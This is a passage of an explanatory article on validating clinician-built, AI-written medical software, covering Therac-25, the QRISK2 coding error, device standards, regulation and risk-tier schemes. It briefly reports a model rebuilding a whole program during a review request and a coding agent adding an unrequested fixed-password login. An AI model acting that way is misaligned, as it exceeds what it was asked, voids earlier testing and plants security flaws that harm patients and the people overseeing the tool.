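Both of these reviews had something definite to check. The audit compared each calculator with its clinical source, and the researchers in the eye study knew which checks were missing. The agent that Deng and colleagues asked to review its own changes was not given the security rules it should enforce. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but a clinician could expect a similar pattern. The question "Is this code correct?" gives the model no standard to check against. If the clinician pastes in the published kidney equation and asks whether every constant in the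 code matches it, there is a good chance the model will flag that 0.7 should be 0.9.

The clinician can then confirm the finding without reading the code, by checking the page's result for a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5 against a trusted calculator. Security reports are harder to judge. The AI audits by Deng and colleagues produced long lists of reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. A clinic manager might ignore such a list, or tell the agent to fix everything on it, including things that weren't broken.

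A model asked to review code can also rewrite it. *What really happens when a dev vibes with the code* (Johnson, 2026) reports a small pilot in which GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 received the same short sorting program with five styles of comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. Claude made minimal changes when the comments were plain, but when they were confident and false, it rebuilt the whole program and GPT-5 rewrote it extensively. Seven developers scored how well the results worked, and the false comments didn't lower the scores. But if a model rewrites a dose calculator during a review, the builder's earlier test results no longer apply, and the builder has to run the tests again.

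## What clinical software assurance requires, and why

Before a patient depends on a medical device's software, its makers must write down what the software is for, how it could hurt someone and how they know it works. They must also retest it after every change, a requirement that long predates language models that can write code. Engineers call this work software assurance. Most of it is needed because of the way software fails, even if it can seem excessive for a dose calculator that took ten minutes to build.

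### Why a good record proves little

When an infusion pump's motor wears out, a hospital can usually solve the problem by switching to another pump of the same model. Software doesn't wear out. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), which the agency still publishes, traces the vast majority of software problems to mistakes in design and development. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. If a pump's program miscalculates the rate for very small babies, the spare pump will make the same error every time it is used for one.

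A long run of correct results is weak evidence that a program handles rare cases correctly, and even weaker once the patients change. Rare cases can become common when a clinic starts to see younger children or its staff start to use the program differently.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Eleven clinics in the US and Canada had one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and government files.

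The machine could treat shallow tumours with a beam of electrons or deeper ones with X-rays, and each mode needed different settings. A clinic in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients with it over two years without a serious accident. On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator who typed fast entered "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor back up, corrected the letter and started the treatment.

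The screen showed the operator's correction, but the machine had not fully acted on it. After the first entry, the software took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam, and it missed the edit because it checked for changes only during the first part of that time. One part of the program then positioned the equipment for electrons while another kept the settings for X-rays, and nothing compared the two before the beam came on.

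The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54", and showed a reading of 6 units of radiation instead of the 202 the operator had requested. It often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to continue, and the beam fired again. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads (an older unit of radiation dose), but later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the treatment.

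AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. The clinic put it back into service, and on 11 April the same operator made the same quick correction for another man, who died three weeks later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then repeated the keystrokes with her until the message reappeared. Making the correction quickly triggered the fault, so it had become more likely as the operator gained experience.

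An overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. Before each treatment, the software ran a setup routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. It checked the position of a key part only if the counter was not zero. The counter was one byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" during one of these passes, and the beam came on at full energy with the part in the wrong place.

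A test that ran the setup routine 256 times with the part in the wrong position would have exposed the Yakima fault on the first attempt. A programmer reading the code could have found it too. The Tyler fault was harder to catch by testing because it depended on timing, but a written requirement that all settings match before the beam comes on would have led to a check that stopped it.

AECL seems to have done little work of this kind. One person wrote the software over several years, with very little documentation and apparently little testing of its separate parts. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion.

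An older model, the Therac-20, had the same editing fault, but it had separate circuits that blocked the beam when the settings were wrong. At the University of Chicago, the fault blew fuses whenever a new class of students started practising on the machine, and nobody was hurt. AECL had left much of that protection out of the Therac-25 because it trusted the software to provide it. The final repairs included a circuit that cut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software did.

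Leveson and Turner could not establish which faults, if any, caused the first three accidents. They also object to blaming the overdoses on individual bugs, because AECL fixed one suspected cause after another and the machine kept injuring people. They advise assuming that more faults remain and making sure that no single one can be catastrophic. A web page that shows a dose is less dangerous than a machine that delivers one, because a clinician stands between the page and the patient, but that clinician may be the only safeguard.

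### Seven years of wrong heart-risk scores

In April 2016, the software company TPP found an error in the QRISK2 calculator it had built into SystmOne, a record system used by about 2,600 practices in England. The calculator did its arithmetic correctly despite the error. QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and general practitioners use it to decide whom to offer statins.

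Practices store diagnoses as short codes. QRISK2 used a set called Read 2, while SystmOne used another called CTV3, so somebody had to match each code with its equivalent in the other set. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said the tool lacked some codes to begin with and errors in the matching made the problem worse. A condition could therefore be in a patient's record without counting correctly towards the score. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 per practice.

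*QRISK2 review process* (Geddes, 2016), a letter from NHS England to practices, dates the earliest affected scores to 2009. The scores were wrong only when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record. Doctors who cleared the boxes and typed the details by hand got the correct score, as did anyone who used QRISK2 online.

TPP could therefore have found the error in 2009 by checking SystmOne's scores against the online version in a web browser. A tester would have created one imaginary patient for each relevant code, let SystmOne calculate the score, and typed the same details into the online version. Testing only a few patients with no recorded illnesses would not have revealed the error.

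MHRA (2016), the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, judged the overall risk to patients low. The average change in the score was fairly small and mattered mainly for people it moved across a treatment threshold, such as the 10% risk at which doctors consider statins. For some patients already taking statins, the mistake was hard to undo, because if the corrected score was below 10%, the doctor couldn't tell whether the patient had never needed a statin or whether the statin had lowered the cholesterol that went into the score.

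People wrote the code for both SystmOne and the Therac-25. SystmOne's QRISK2 error is the closer parallel for a clinician who asks an AI model to write a tool that reads hospital records, because even a perfect formula will not help if it receives the wrong data.

### The standards and their current editions

Several documents set out how to prevent such errors. They overlap, and a maker often follows more than one.

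| Document | What it covers | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Finding, rating and controlling the risks of a medical device | Third edition, 2019 |
| IEC 62304 | Developing and maintaining medical device software | 2006, amended in 2015 |
| FDA's validation principles | Showing that device software meets its users' needs | 2002, with one section since replaced |
| DCB0129 | Clinical risk management by makers of health IT in England | Version 4.2, 2018 |
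| DCB0160 | Clinical risk management by English organisations that use health IT | Version 3.2, 2018 |

A second edition of IEC 62304 has been in preparation for years. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device rules, reported in July 2026 that the final draft was not due until 2028 and that publication might be delayed until 2029. FDA's principles explain a regulation that the agency replaced in February 2026 with one based on the international standard ISO 13485. FDA considers the requirements of the two regulations substantially similar, though.

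The English standards are also being revised. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) explains that health bodies must currently "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Recent changes in the law allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers.

### From intended use to safety class

The paracetamol calculator that calculated a double dose for a child shows how the standards work in practice. Its builder asked for 15 mg per kilogram of body weight but did not mention pounds or a maximum dose.

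The first document is a statement of intended use. For this tool it might be: "Nurses and doctors on the children's ward use this page to calculate one dose of paracetamol by mouth for a patient aged 1 to 17 who weighs at least 10 kg." This excludes newborns and paracetamol given through a drip, which need different rules. A person who vibe codes a tool usually has an intended use in mind, but a colleague who receives the link a month later can't know what it was.

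Next, under ISO 14971, the maker lists the hazards and rates each by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. If a nurse enters 44 for a child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kg), the page shows 660 mg instead of 300 mg. One such dose would probably not injure a healthy child. Four a day would total 132 mg per kilogram, well above the usual daily maximum, and several days of that could seriously damage the liver. A dose that is too low would more often leave pain or fever untreated, which is less severe.

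Producing this list takes clinical knowledge, so a doctor or nurse may do it better than a programmer. But nothing in vibe coding leads the builder to list hazards, because the conversation with the model is about what the page should do rather than what it might do by mistake.

The severity of the harm then determines the safety class under IEC 62304. Class A is for software that can't cause an unacceptable risk of injury, class B for software that could cause a minor injury, and class C for software that could cause death or serious injury. When assigning the class, the maker has to assume that the software will fail, because nobody can calculate the odds of an undiscovered design error. AECL's estimate of 1 in 100 billion would therefore not have affected the class.

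On its own, the paracetamol page belongs in class C, despite being only a few lines long. The class can be lower if something outside the software reliably prevents the harm, as the Therac-20's circuits did. A pharmacist who recalculates every dose from the child's measured weight might count as such a safeguard, but a nurse who copies the number from the page would not. Higher classes require more work, including a detailed design for class C. The builder of a vibe-coded tool may never ask what class it belongs in, and is likely to judge it by how simple it looks.

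### Requirements, design and code

FDA's guidance treats written requirements as a precondition, because without them there is nothing to validate the software against. They should cover every input and output, the permitted ranges, the default values and what happens after an invalid entry. The paracetamol page could have five:

1. The page accepts weight in kilograms only and shows the unit next to the box.
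2. It asks for the child's age and withholds the dose if the weight is unusual for that age, until the user confirms the weight.
3. It calculates 15 mg per kilogram, up to a maximum of 1,000 mg.
4. It shows no dose if an entry is blank, isn't a number or falls outside the intended use.
5. It clears the dose as soon as the user changes any entry.

The second requirement is needed because a simple weight limit wouldn't catch the pounds error. A weight of 44 kg is normal for a 12-year-old but very unusual for a 6-year-old. The fifth guards against faults like the one at Tyler, where the screen showed the new entry while the machine still used the old settings. If a nurse notices the mistake and changes 44 to 20, a page that keeps showing 660 mg until someone presses "calculate" again could still lead to an overdose.

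People who build software by chatting with an AI often state only some of the requirements. The prompts for the SMILE calculator, for example, left out the permitted ranges.

The design describes how the program will meet the requirements. For the paracetamol page, it might put the dose calculation in one place, separate from the screen, and keep the usual weights for each age in a single table with its source and date. FDA wants a complete design so that the programmer doesn't have to improvise. In vibe coding, the model improvises the whole design, and the builder may never learn, for example, that the page calculates the dose once for the screen and again for the printout. If the model later corrects only one calculation, the nurse's screen and the paper chart will show different doses.

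Someone other than the author should then read the code and compare it with the design. FDA considers such inspections very effective because a reader can find mistakes before the program runs and examine each one separately. Vibe coding in the strict sense means accepting code without reading it, so it omits this step.

### Tests and the hazard record

A unit test checks one part of the program by itself. For the dose calculation, a weight of 20 kg should give 300 mg, 66 kg should give 990 mg, and 67 kg should give 1,000 mg instead of 1,005. The tester writes down these expected doses before running the code. The FDA regards a test as successful if it finds an error, and warns that testing only the usual cases is not enough.

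In a system test, a tester uses the whole page as a nurse would. This can catch failures between parts that work separately, as happened with the QRISK2 formula and the SystmOne records. The old dose that stays on the screen is another example. The calculation would pass every unit test, and only someone who changed an entry on the page would see the problem.

These tests verify the page against its requirements. Validation requires nurses to try it on the ward, where they might discover that the unit disappears on a small phone screen or that the scales in one room display pounds. The *IEC 62304 Guide* from IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, notes that IEC 62304 doesn't cover validation of the finished device, so a maker can follow the standard fully and still have to validate the device. A builder who is also the only user gets some validation by using the tool, but learns little about how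 anyone else would use it.

The maker then brings the hazards, controls and tests together in one record. For the paracetamol page, part of it could look like this:

| Hazard | Possible harm | Control | Test and expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| User enters the weight in pounds | Liver damage from repeated overdoses | Page compares weight with age | Age 6, weight 44: no dose until the user confirms |
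| Heavy teenager gets more than an adult dose | Liver damage from repeated overdoses | Maximum of 1,000 mg | Age 16, weight 90: 1,000 mg |
| Old dose stays on screen after a correction | Overdose or underdose | Page clears the dose after any change | Enter 44 and confirm, then change it to 20: the 660 mg disappears |
| Page treats a blank weight as zero | Delay or a missed dose | Page rejects blank entries | Age 6, no weight: a message and no dose |

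A full record would also give each test's result, date and software version. The English standards call a similar document a hazard log. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* page for suppliers requires the log to show every update, with version numbers or timestamps, so that a reviewer can follow a hazard from discovery to control and later monitoring.

Omissions are easy to see in the record because a hazard with no control has an empty cell, as does a control that nobody has tested. FDA also recommends tracing each piece of code back to a requirement. This is particularly useful with coding agents, which sometimes add things nobody requested. The agent that responded to a login error by writing a second login with a fixed password produced code that matched no requirement, so a reviewer tracing it back would have had reason to ask why it was there.

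Vibe-coded tools seldom seem to come with a record like this. The builder's chat history may contain some of this information, but it mixes requests, abandoned ideas and error messages, and doesn't show which hazards nobody considered.

### Release and later changes

At release, a named person approves a specific version of the software after reviewing the evidence and any known faults. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered health or care professional who oversees this work. The manufacturer also writes a safety case report, which sets out the evidence that the system is safe enough to use. Under DCB0160, the hospital adopting the system assesses the risks again in its own setting, because a page that is safe on a ward with a pharmacist may not be safe on one without.

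On a browser platform, the builder can release a tool by pressing "publish", without anyone else's approval. Unless the builder keeps a copy of each version, nobody can later work out which version produced a particular patient's dose.

The strongest numerical evidence for controlling software changes comes from FDA, which examined 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those (79%), the defect was introduced by a change made after the product first went on sale. These figures are old, and they don't show how risky any one change is, because FDA didn't count the changes that caused no recall. But the companies had legal duties to test their products, so a clinician who changes a tool through a chat window is unlikely to run a smaller risk.

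FDA therefore wants the maker to reconsider the whole program after even a small change and to repeat earlier tests on the parts it might have affected, which programmers call regression testing. If the builder asks an agent to enlarge the text and the agent rewrites the page without the 1,000 mg maximum, the test for a 90 kg teenager will return 1,350 mg and show that the maximum is missing. Once the tests exist, rerunning them takes little time.

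FDA wrote in 2002 that software needs more control than hardware, although managers may think it needs less because it is so quick and easy to change. Language models have made changes even quicker, and a single request can now replace every line of a program. The model, the hosting platform or a borrowed package may also change without the builder doing anything.

### Whether the standards fit code that a model wrote

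A builder might object that these standards do not suit vibe coding. They seem to assume that people plan and design a program before writing it, whereas vibe coding starts with something that runs and improves it through conversation. The same request may produce different code tomorrow, and there is no programmer to question about it. Focus groups of manufacturers, health organisations and clinical safety officers gave the objection some support when they told NHS England that the current standards do not adequately cover AI or modern development methods.

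However, most of the evidence in the hazard record does not depend on who wrote the code. For example, a tester can check whether a page shows 1,000 mg for a 90 kg teenager without knowing who programmed it. FDA's principles prescribe no particular order of work and list rapid prototyping among the acceptable approaches. They also cover code that a device maker bought, commissioned or downloaded, and the maker remains responsible for showing that it works. Code written by a person needs the same evidence. A human programmer wrote the Therac-25 software, and when lawyers questioned AECL's staff, none of them could describe his education or experience.

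Generated code makes some assurance requirements harder to meet, including the requirement that documents do more than describe the finished program. A model can write a set of software requirements from existing code within minutes, but if the code has no maximum dose, the requirements probably won't have one either. The requirements have to come from a clinical source, such as the hospital's formulary. They can still be written after a prototype exists, if the builder is willing to discover that the prototype is wrong.

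FDA also calls self-validation "extremely difficult" and advises small firms to find reviewers who did not take part in the design. A new chat with the same model is a poor substitute for such a reviewer because separate runs often make the same mistakes. A colleague who works out twenty doses by hand, without looking at the page, would provide better evidence with little effort.

FDA also expects companies to validate the software tools they use to build a device. This is difficult with a language model, which can't be tested once and then trusted to behave the same way on every request, so the practical approach is to check everything it produces. FDA's newer guidance on software used in production and quality systems doesn't remove this need, because it replaced only the section of the 2002 principles about such software.

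The most serious obstacle may be a lack of competence. Leveson and Turner wrote that a couple of programming courses do not qualify anyone to produce safety-critical software, and many clinicians who vibe code have taken none. A clinician can write the intended use, the hazards and most of the expected answers for the paracetamol page, but a class C tool needs an engineer to judge the design and read the code.

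FDA bases the amount of work it expects on the complexity and risk of the software, and explicitly not on the size of the firm. A clinician whose tool is simple and could do little harm therefore has less to do, but someone building a dangerous tool alone is expected to do as much as a large firm would for the same tool.

Standards bodies have so far said little about code written by AI. According to IntuitionLabs, the July 2026 draft of the new IEC 62304 puts its guidance on AI in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements. In its 2026 consultation, NHS England asks 41 questions, including whether the guidance should extend to "AI-enabled technology" and whether the standards should accommodate newer development methods. None is about ordinary software written by a language model. For now, such code has to meet the same requirements as any other.

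### How often hospitals follow the English standards

Many products already in use don't have the evidence that DCB0129 and DCB0160 require. An August 2026 press release from BMJ Group describes a survey of NHS trusts and regional health boards in England, which together used 14,848 digital health technologies. The researchers found that 70% had no documented safety assurance and only 17% were fully assured. Missing documents don't prove that a product is unsafe, and the survey left out general practices. But a product can be in daily use for years before anyone finds a fault that a simple comparison would have revealed, as happened with QRISK2.

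The organisations averaged about one full-time clinical safety officer each, or 60 to 70 technologies per officer. Comments in the survey suggested that this staffing figure was an overestimate, because many officers also had other duties. A clinician can now build a tool in an afternoon, and each one that staff use for patient care adds to the number an officer has to cover.

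## Which clinician-built tools must be validated

A clinical safety officer with 60 or 70 technologies to cover can't give every new tool the same attention. The law sets some priorities by requiring evidence for medical devices and protection for patient data. But some clinician-built tools that affect care aren't covered by those rules, and others are covered without anyone noticing. Two research groups have proposed schemes for deciding how much checking a tool needs, and the schemes call for different amounts of checking for a program as small as the eye-injection calculator.

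### Intended use

In the US, the EU and the UK, whether a product is legally a medical device depends on its intended use, the purpose for which its maker offers it. Software with a medical purpose of its own, such as diagnosing a disease or guiding its treatment, counts as software as a medical device, whether a person or a language model wrote the code. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that switches on a light. The app isn't a device if its maker offers it for general lighting, but it is one if the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients.

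A disclaimer doesn't necessarily change a tool's intended use. FDA considers the maker's labels, advertising and statements, and its regulation also covers uses the maker knows about but never advertised. If the builder of the paracetamol calculator writes "for education only" on the page but sends the link to the children's ward, the ward's use would be better evidence of the calculator's purpose than the label.

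### What the FDA leaves alone

In the US, FDA doesn't count licensed practitioners as manufacturers if they make software solely for their own professional practice and don't promote it for general use. They don't have to register, list the product or submit it for review, even if it is a medical device. In FDA's example, a doctor builds an app that records a patient's heart signal through a phone. Other doctors in the same group practice may also give it to their patients, but the doctor who built it becomes a manufacturer if they promote it to physicians elsewhere. The example leaves open whether a hospital with hundreds of doctors counts as one practice. A clinic manager without a licence to practise couldn't use this exemption.

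Tools with a wider audience can also avoid the device rules if they perform simple calculations that medical schools teach and clinicians routinely use. FDA calls this enforcement discretion, meaning the software may be a device but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the requirements. Its examples include body mass index, the Glasgow Coma Scale and a delivery date estimator. FDA does regulate software that calculates doses for radiation therapy. A paracetamol calculator falls between these examples.

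This leniency depends on the calculation being familiar and low in risk, but the code for a familiar calculation can still be faulty. Krohn-Grimberghe had to correct the code for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which is on the list. FDA strongly recommends that makers of such tools follow its quality rules anyway, but it doesn't check whether they do.

Software that makes recommendations can fall outside the legal definition of a device altogether. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it must meet four conditions:

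1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

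The metformin page meets the first two conditions, because a clinician types in a single laboratory result. The third is less clear, since "can start" is one specific answer rather than a list of options. In its January 2026 guidance, FDA says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. To meet the fourth, the page should show the creatinine, the eGFR, the equation and the limits from the drug's label, and point out missing data. A page that showed only "can start" would probably be a device.

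Showing the basis for an answer helps a doctor check it, but a page that names the right equation can still contain the wrong constant. FDA recommends that such software also include a description of how its maker validated it, but FDA doesn't review that description if the software isn't a medical device.

The FDA is stricter about software for urgent decisions, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the software's reasoning and is more prone to automation bias. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease may be exempt from the device rules, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is not.

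Software that makes recommendations to patients is a device too. However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules for apps that simply remind patients of a dosing schedule someone has already set. The Cataract Calendar would probably fall under this exception in the US if the surgeon chose the drops and the program only displayed them. If the program changed the drops because a patient had diabetes, it would be recommending treatment.

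### Patient data

The booking system that let strangers read appointments isn't a medical device, because FDA treats scheduling and similar office work as administrative. But it is subject to privacy law, which in the US is mainly the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). HIPAA's Security Rule requires healthcare providers to assess the risks to electronic patient records and control who can see them. A company that stores the records for a provider must also sign a contract accepting duties under HIPAA. A practice that loads its records into a browser platform without such a contract therefore violates HIPAA even if no stranger finds them.

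Alqheedan and Alzughaibi list two-factor login, encryption and recovery within 72 hours among the Security Rule's core requirements. These explicit requirements come from an update the US health department proposed in January 2025, so a hospital shouldn't assume all three are already law.

EU and UK data protection law gives health data extra protection and usually requires an organisation to assess the risks before processing such data on a large scale.

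None of these laws covers whether a formula is correct. The paracetamol calculator stores no names and sends no data, so it could pass a privacy review even if it doubled a child's dose.

### The European Union

A company usually needs an outside body to assess software for diagnosis or treatment before selling it in the EU. A hospital can avoid this assessment for a device it makes and uses itself. Taylor (2023) explains in *Euro Roundup* that these in-house devices are exempt from most of the device regulation but must still meet its general safety and performance requirements. The consultancy Enzyme notes that the exemption can cover software a hospital develops for its own staff to use on site.

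The conditions are demanding for a tool that someone built in an afternoon. The hospital must have a quality management system, document the device's design and performance, publish a declaration about it, review experience from clinical use and correct any problems. Romania's medicines agency, ANMDMR (2023), adds that the hospital must not produce the device on an industrial scale and that the device must meet patient needs that no equivalent approved device can meet as well. The last condition could rule out many clinician-built calculators, because being free and quicker to open benefits staff but does not meet an unmet patient need.

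No outside body has to approve the hospital's decision in advance. Norway's medicines agency, Legemiddelverket, applies the same regulation. Its guidance, *Egentilvirkning av medisinsk utstyr*, tells institutions to judge for themselves whether they meet every condition and advises them to document their reasoning. According to the law firm PLMJ, member states may also restrict in-house devices.

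Assuming that the paracetamol calculator counts as a device, its status could change as more people use it:

| Who uses it | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor who built it | Doctor isn't a manufacturer | Hospital must meet the in-house conditions |
| Colleagues at the same hospital | Fine in a group practice, unclear in a large hospital | Same conditions |
| Doctors at other hospitals | Builder becomes a manufacturer by promoting it | Exemption ends if the hospital transfers it |
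| The hospital's own patients at home | Device, though the exemption for a doctor's own practice may apply | Exemption may still apply, because in-house use can be remote |

The EU's AI Act probably doesn't cover this calculator. The Act regulates systems that infer how to produce their outputs, but the calculator applies a fixed formula, even though an AI system wrote its code. A clinician-built tool that uses a language model while it runs is more likely to fall under the Act. Even then, the Act's high-risk rules for medical devices apply only to devices that need an outside assessment, so they don't seem to apply to a genuine in-house device.

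Alqheedan and Alzughaibi write that those high-risk rules take effect on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028, so a hospital should check the current date before making plans.

### The United Kingdom

British law also defines a device by its intended medical purpose, but its in-house exemption has a weaker legal basis. MHRA's *General information on the Health Institution Exemption* states that the UK regulations contain no such exemption for general devices, including software. MHRA allows the exemption as a long-standing practice if institutions follow its conditions, and it intends to put the exemption into law. Northern Ireland follows the EU device rules.

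An NHS hospital that uses this exemption must still consider DCB0160, a clinical safety standard that covers health IT whether or not it is a device. Ong and colleagues also suggest the NHS's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a checklist for digital products, as a starting point for clinicians who want to take a tool further.

### Tools that nobody reports

A hospital can apply these rules only to software it knows about. Ong and colleagues warn of "shadow IT", the informal use of tools without institutional oversight. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi cite a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 29% had enforced policies for keeping an inventory of their AI. Even a complete AI inventory might leave out the injection calculator, because the finished program contains no AI.

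A tool can also come to be used beyond its original purpose. A doctor might build the metformin page for one clinic, a colleague might bookmark it, and a year later a nurse at another hospital might be using it. The tool's legal position could change even though its code stayed the same and nobody had a reason to fill in a form.

Developers also don't need to seek re-evaluation for minor, iterative changes, according to FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*. That is reasonable if the developer knows a change is minor, but a clinician who uses a coding agent may not know that.

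### Two schemes for matching checks to risk

Ong and colleagues propose three tiers based on who uses a tool and what it does.

- Tier 1 is for personal tools that involve no patient data and have no bearing on clinical decisions. The builder tests the tool and keeps a record of the prompts and earlier versions.
- Tier 2 is for administrative tools that a team or department uses and that may affect care indirectly. A second person reviews the logic, a named person maintains the tool, and the builder tells the hospital's IT or information governance team.
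- Tier 3 is for tools that patients use, that handle identifiable data or that could directly influence clinical decisions. These need formal validation and the institution's approval before use, preferably with help from a professional developer.

The tiers are easy to remember, but they are not a guide to the law. Ong and colleagues think device rules probably won't apply to Tier 2, but one of the Tier 2 examples is a program that outlines structures in medical images, and FDA generally treats software that analyses medical images as a device.

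VIBE-HI, a more cautious framework by Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, assigns each tool to one of four tiers. The tier depends on whether the tool handles identifiable patient data, whether its output informs a treatment decision, whether the clinician can verify that output independently, and whether the tool affects one person or an institution. The riskiest of these factors sets the tier, even if the other three indicate low risk.

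| Tier | Typical tool | Clinician's role | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Personal study aid | Builds it alone | Prompt log and basic security |
| Yellow | Department dashboard with no patient data | Builds it with peer review | Security scan and a departmental owner |
| Orange | Tool with identifiable patient data | Builds it with an engineer | Formal testing, with a clinical and an engineering owner |
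| Red | Treatment advice that a clinician may not check | Supplies the requirements | Engineers write and validate the code, and the institution signs it off |

VIBE-HI has no question about whether the user is a patient. Its question about verification refers only to clinicians, although a patient following a calendar of eye drops is less able to spot a mistake than the surgeon who prescribed them. The three tiers are better here because any tool for patients belongs in Tier 3.

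Nobody has tested whether either scheme prevents harm. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi tried theirs on four cases, one of them hypothetical, and acknowledge they don't know whether different reviewers would put the same tool in the same tier.

### The injection calculator under both schemes

Ong and colleagues put the injection calculator in Tier 1 because only its developer uses it and it performs simple arithmetic. But Tier 1 tools must also have no bearing on clinical decisions, and Ong and colleagues say that clinicians calculate the time since the last injection to determine the next interval.

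Their choice has some merit, because the program reports how much time has passed and recommends nothing. The doctor still examines the eye, chooses the next interval and can count the weeks on a calendar if the number looks odd. The FDA is lenient about delivery date estimators, which do similar arithmetic.

However, a wrong number could easily lead to a wrong decision. Suppose a patient has an injection on 3 April and returns on 13 May, after five weeks and five days, with fluid leaking in the eye again. The doctor wants to shorten the interval by two weeks, to about four. The version that swaps the day and month of typed dates would show ten weeks, so the doctor would set the next interval at eight weeks, even though the eye was already leaking before six.

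VIBE-HI would rate the calculator as follows:

| Question | Answer for the injection calculator | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Does it handle identifiable patient data? | No, if it stores only two dates or nothing at all | Green or Yellow |
| Does the output inform treatment? | Yes, the doctor adjusts the next interval from it | Orange or Red |
| Can the clinician verify the output? | Yes, but the doctor may not do so | Red if the doctor acts without checking |
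| Does it affect one person or an institution? | One clinician uses it | Green |

The calculator is therefore at least Orange. Red seems more likely in practice, because recounting the weeks would use up the 30 seconds the tool saves.

In Tier 1, the doctor could test the calculator and start using it without anyone else testing it. In Orange, an engineer would have to help build it, and it would need formal testing. In Red, the doctor would only describe what it should do, and engineers would write the program. Ong and colleagues checked the code and its outputs by hand, but another Tier 1 builder might be unable to read the code. If that builder tested only dates after the 12th of the month, swapping the day and month might never produce a plausible wrong answer in the tests.

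VIBE-HI's question about treatment seems the better one. If the doctor shared the link, the calculator would move to Tier 2 and a second person would review its logic. But a wrong interval is as risky for the doctor's own patients as for a colleague's.

### The dispute over burden

If the formal checks required by the stricter answer took 20 hours of staff time, the injection calculator would have to save 30 seconds on each of 2,400 patients to recover that time. One doctor might need a year or more to see that many. Few people would build such a tool under that requirement, and some might build it without telling anyone.

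Without the calculator, doctors would go back to counting weeks themselves, which also risks error. Ong and colleagues call manual counting error-prone, especially in a busy clinic, but they didn't measure how often it goes wrong. A home-made spreadsheet may have had no review either. FDA compares simple medical calculators to paper charts and spreadsheets, which is part of the argument for leaving such calculators alone.

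Alqheedan and Alzughaibi accept that VIBE-HI may over-regulate some low-risk tools, but argue that checking a clinical tool too little is worse than checking it too much. That is true of a dangerous tool, but they don't count the mistakes people make without the tool. However, a program repeats its fault for every patient whose dates trigger it, while a tired doctor's miscounts vary from one patient to the next. Nobody seems to have compared the two error rates, so it isn't clear whether an unvalidated calculator is safer than mental arithmetic.

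For commercial products, the dispute is whether a company must throw away vibe-coded software and start again. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) argues that it doesn't, because compliance depends on evidence about the code, not on who wrote it. The consultancy proposes keeping the original program, surrounding it with new code that rejects bad inputs, handles crashes and blocks results outside an expected range, and then testing the whole system against written requirements. The surrounding code wouldn't stop a plausible wrong answer, such as an eGFR of 39 instead of 53, so the tests would have to catch it.

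Innolitics sells this kind of work, and its approach suits a company that expects revenue better than a doctor with a free web page. Its main argument still applies to smaller projects, because a hospital can collect evidence about a clinician's program without rewriting it.

High-risk tools also don't all have to take the same amount of work to check. Because the injection calculator informs treatment, someone other than its builder should check it. But it has two inputs and one output, so a colleague with a calendar could do a useful check in an hour. Checking a program that reads hospital records and recommends treatment for sepsis could take months. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi suggest an intake form that takes minutes, followed by a register of each tool's purpose, tier, owner and review date. That would be little work even for a calculator that someone built in fifteen minutes.

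### Who answers for a fault

Having a language model write the code doesn't relieve a clinician of responsibility. FDA treats the person who writes the specifications for a medical app as its manufacturer when a developer only turns them into software, unless someone else takes full responsibility for making and distributing the app. By the same reasoning, a doctor who describes an app in prompts and then promotes it to other doctors would be its manufacturer. FDA doesn't count companies that only provide development tools or hosting as manufacturers.

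According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), a 2026 brief from the American Medical Association gives physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations separate duties to prevent harm from clinical AI. The association argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they don't control much of its development and deployment.

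The brief is a professional body's position, not law, and it concerns clinical AI tools, not ordinary programs that AI wrote. Its argument could reasonably extend to a nurse who uses the paracetamol page after the hospital has approved it. It gives much less protection to the clinician who built the page, who is both physician and developer in the association's terms, having chosen the requirements, accepted the code and decided how to test it.

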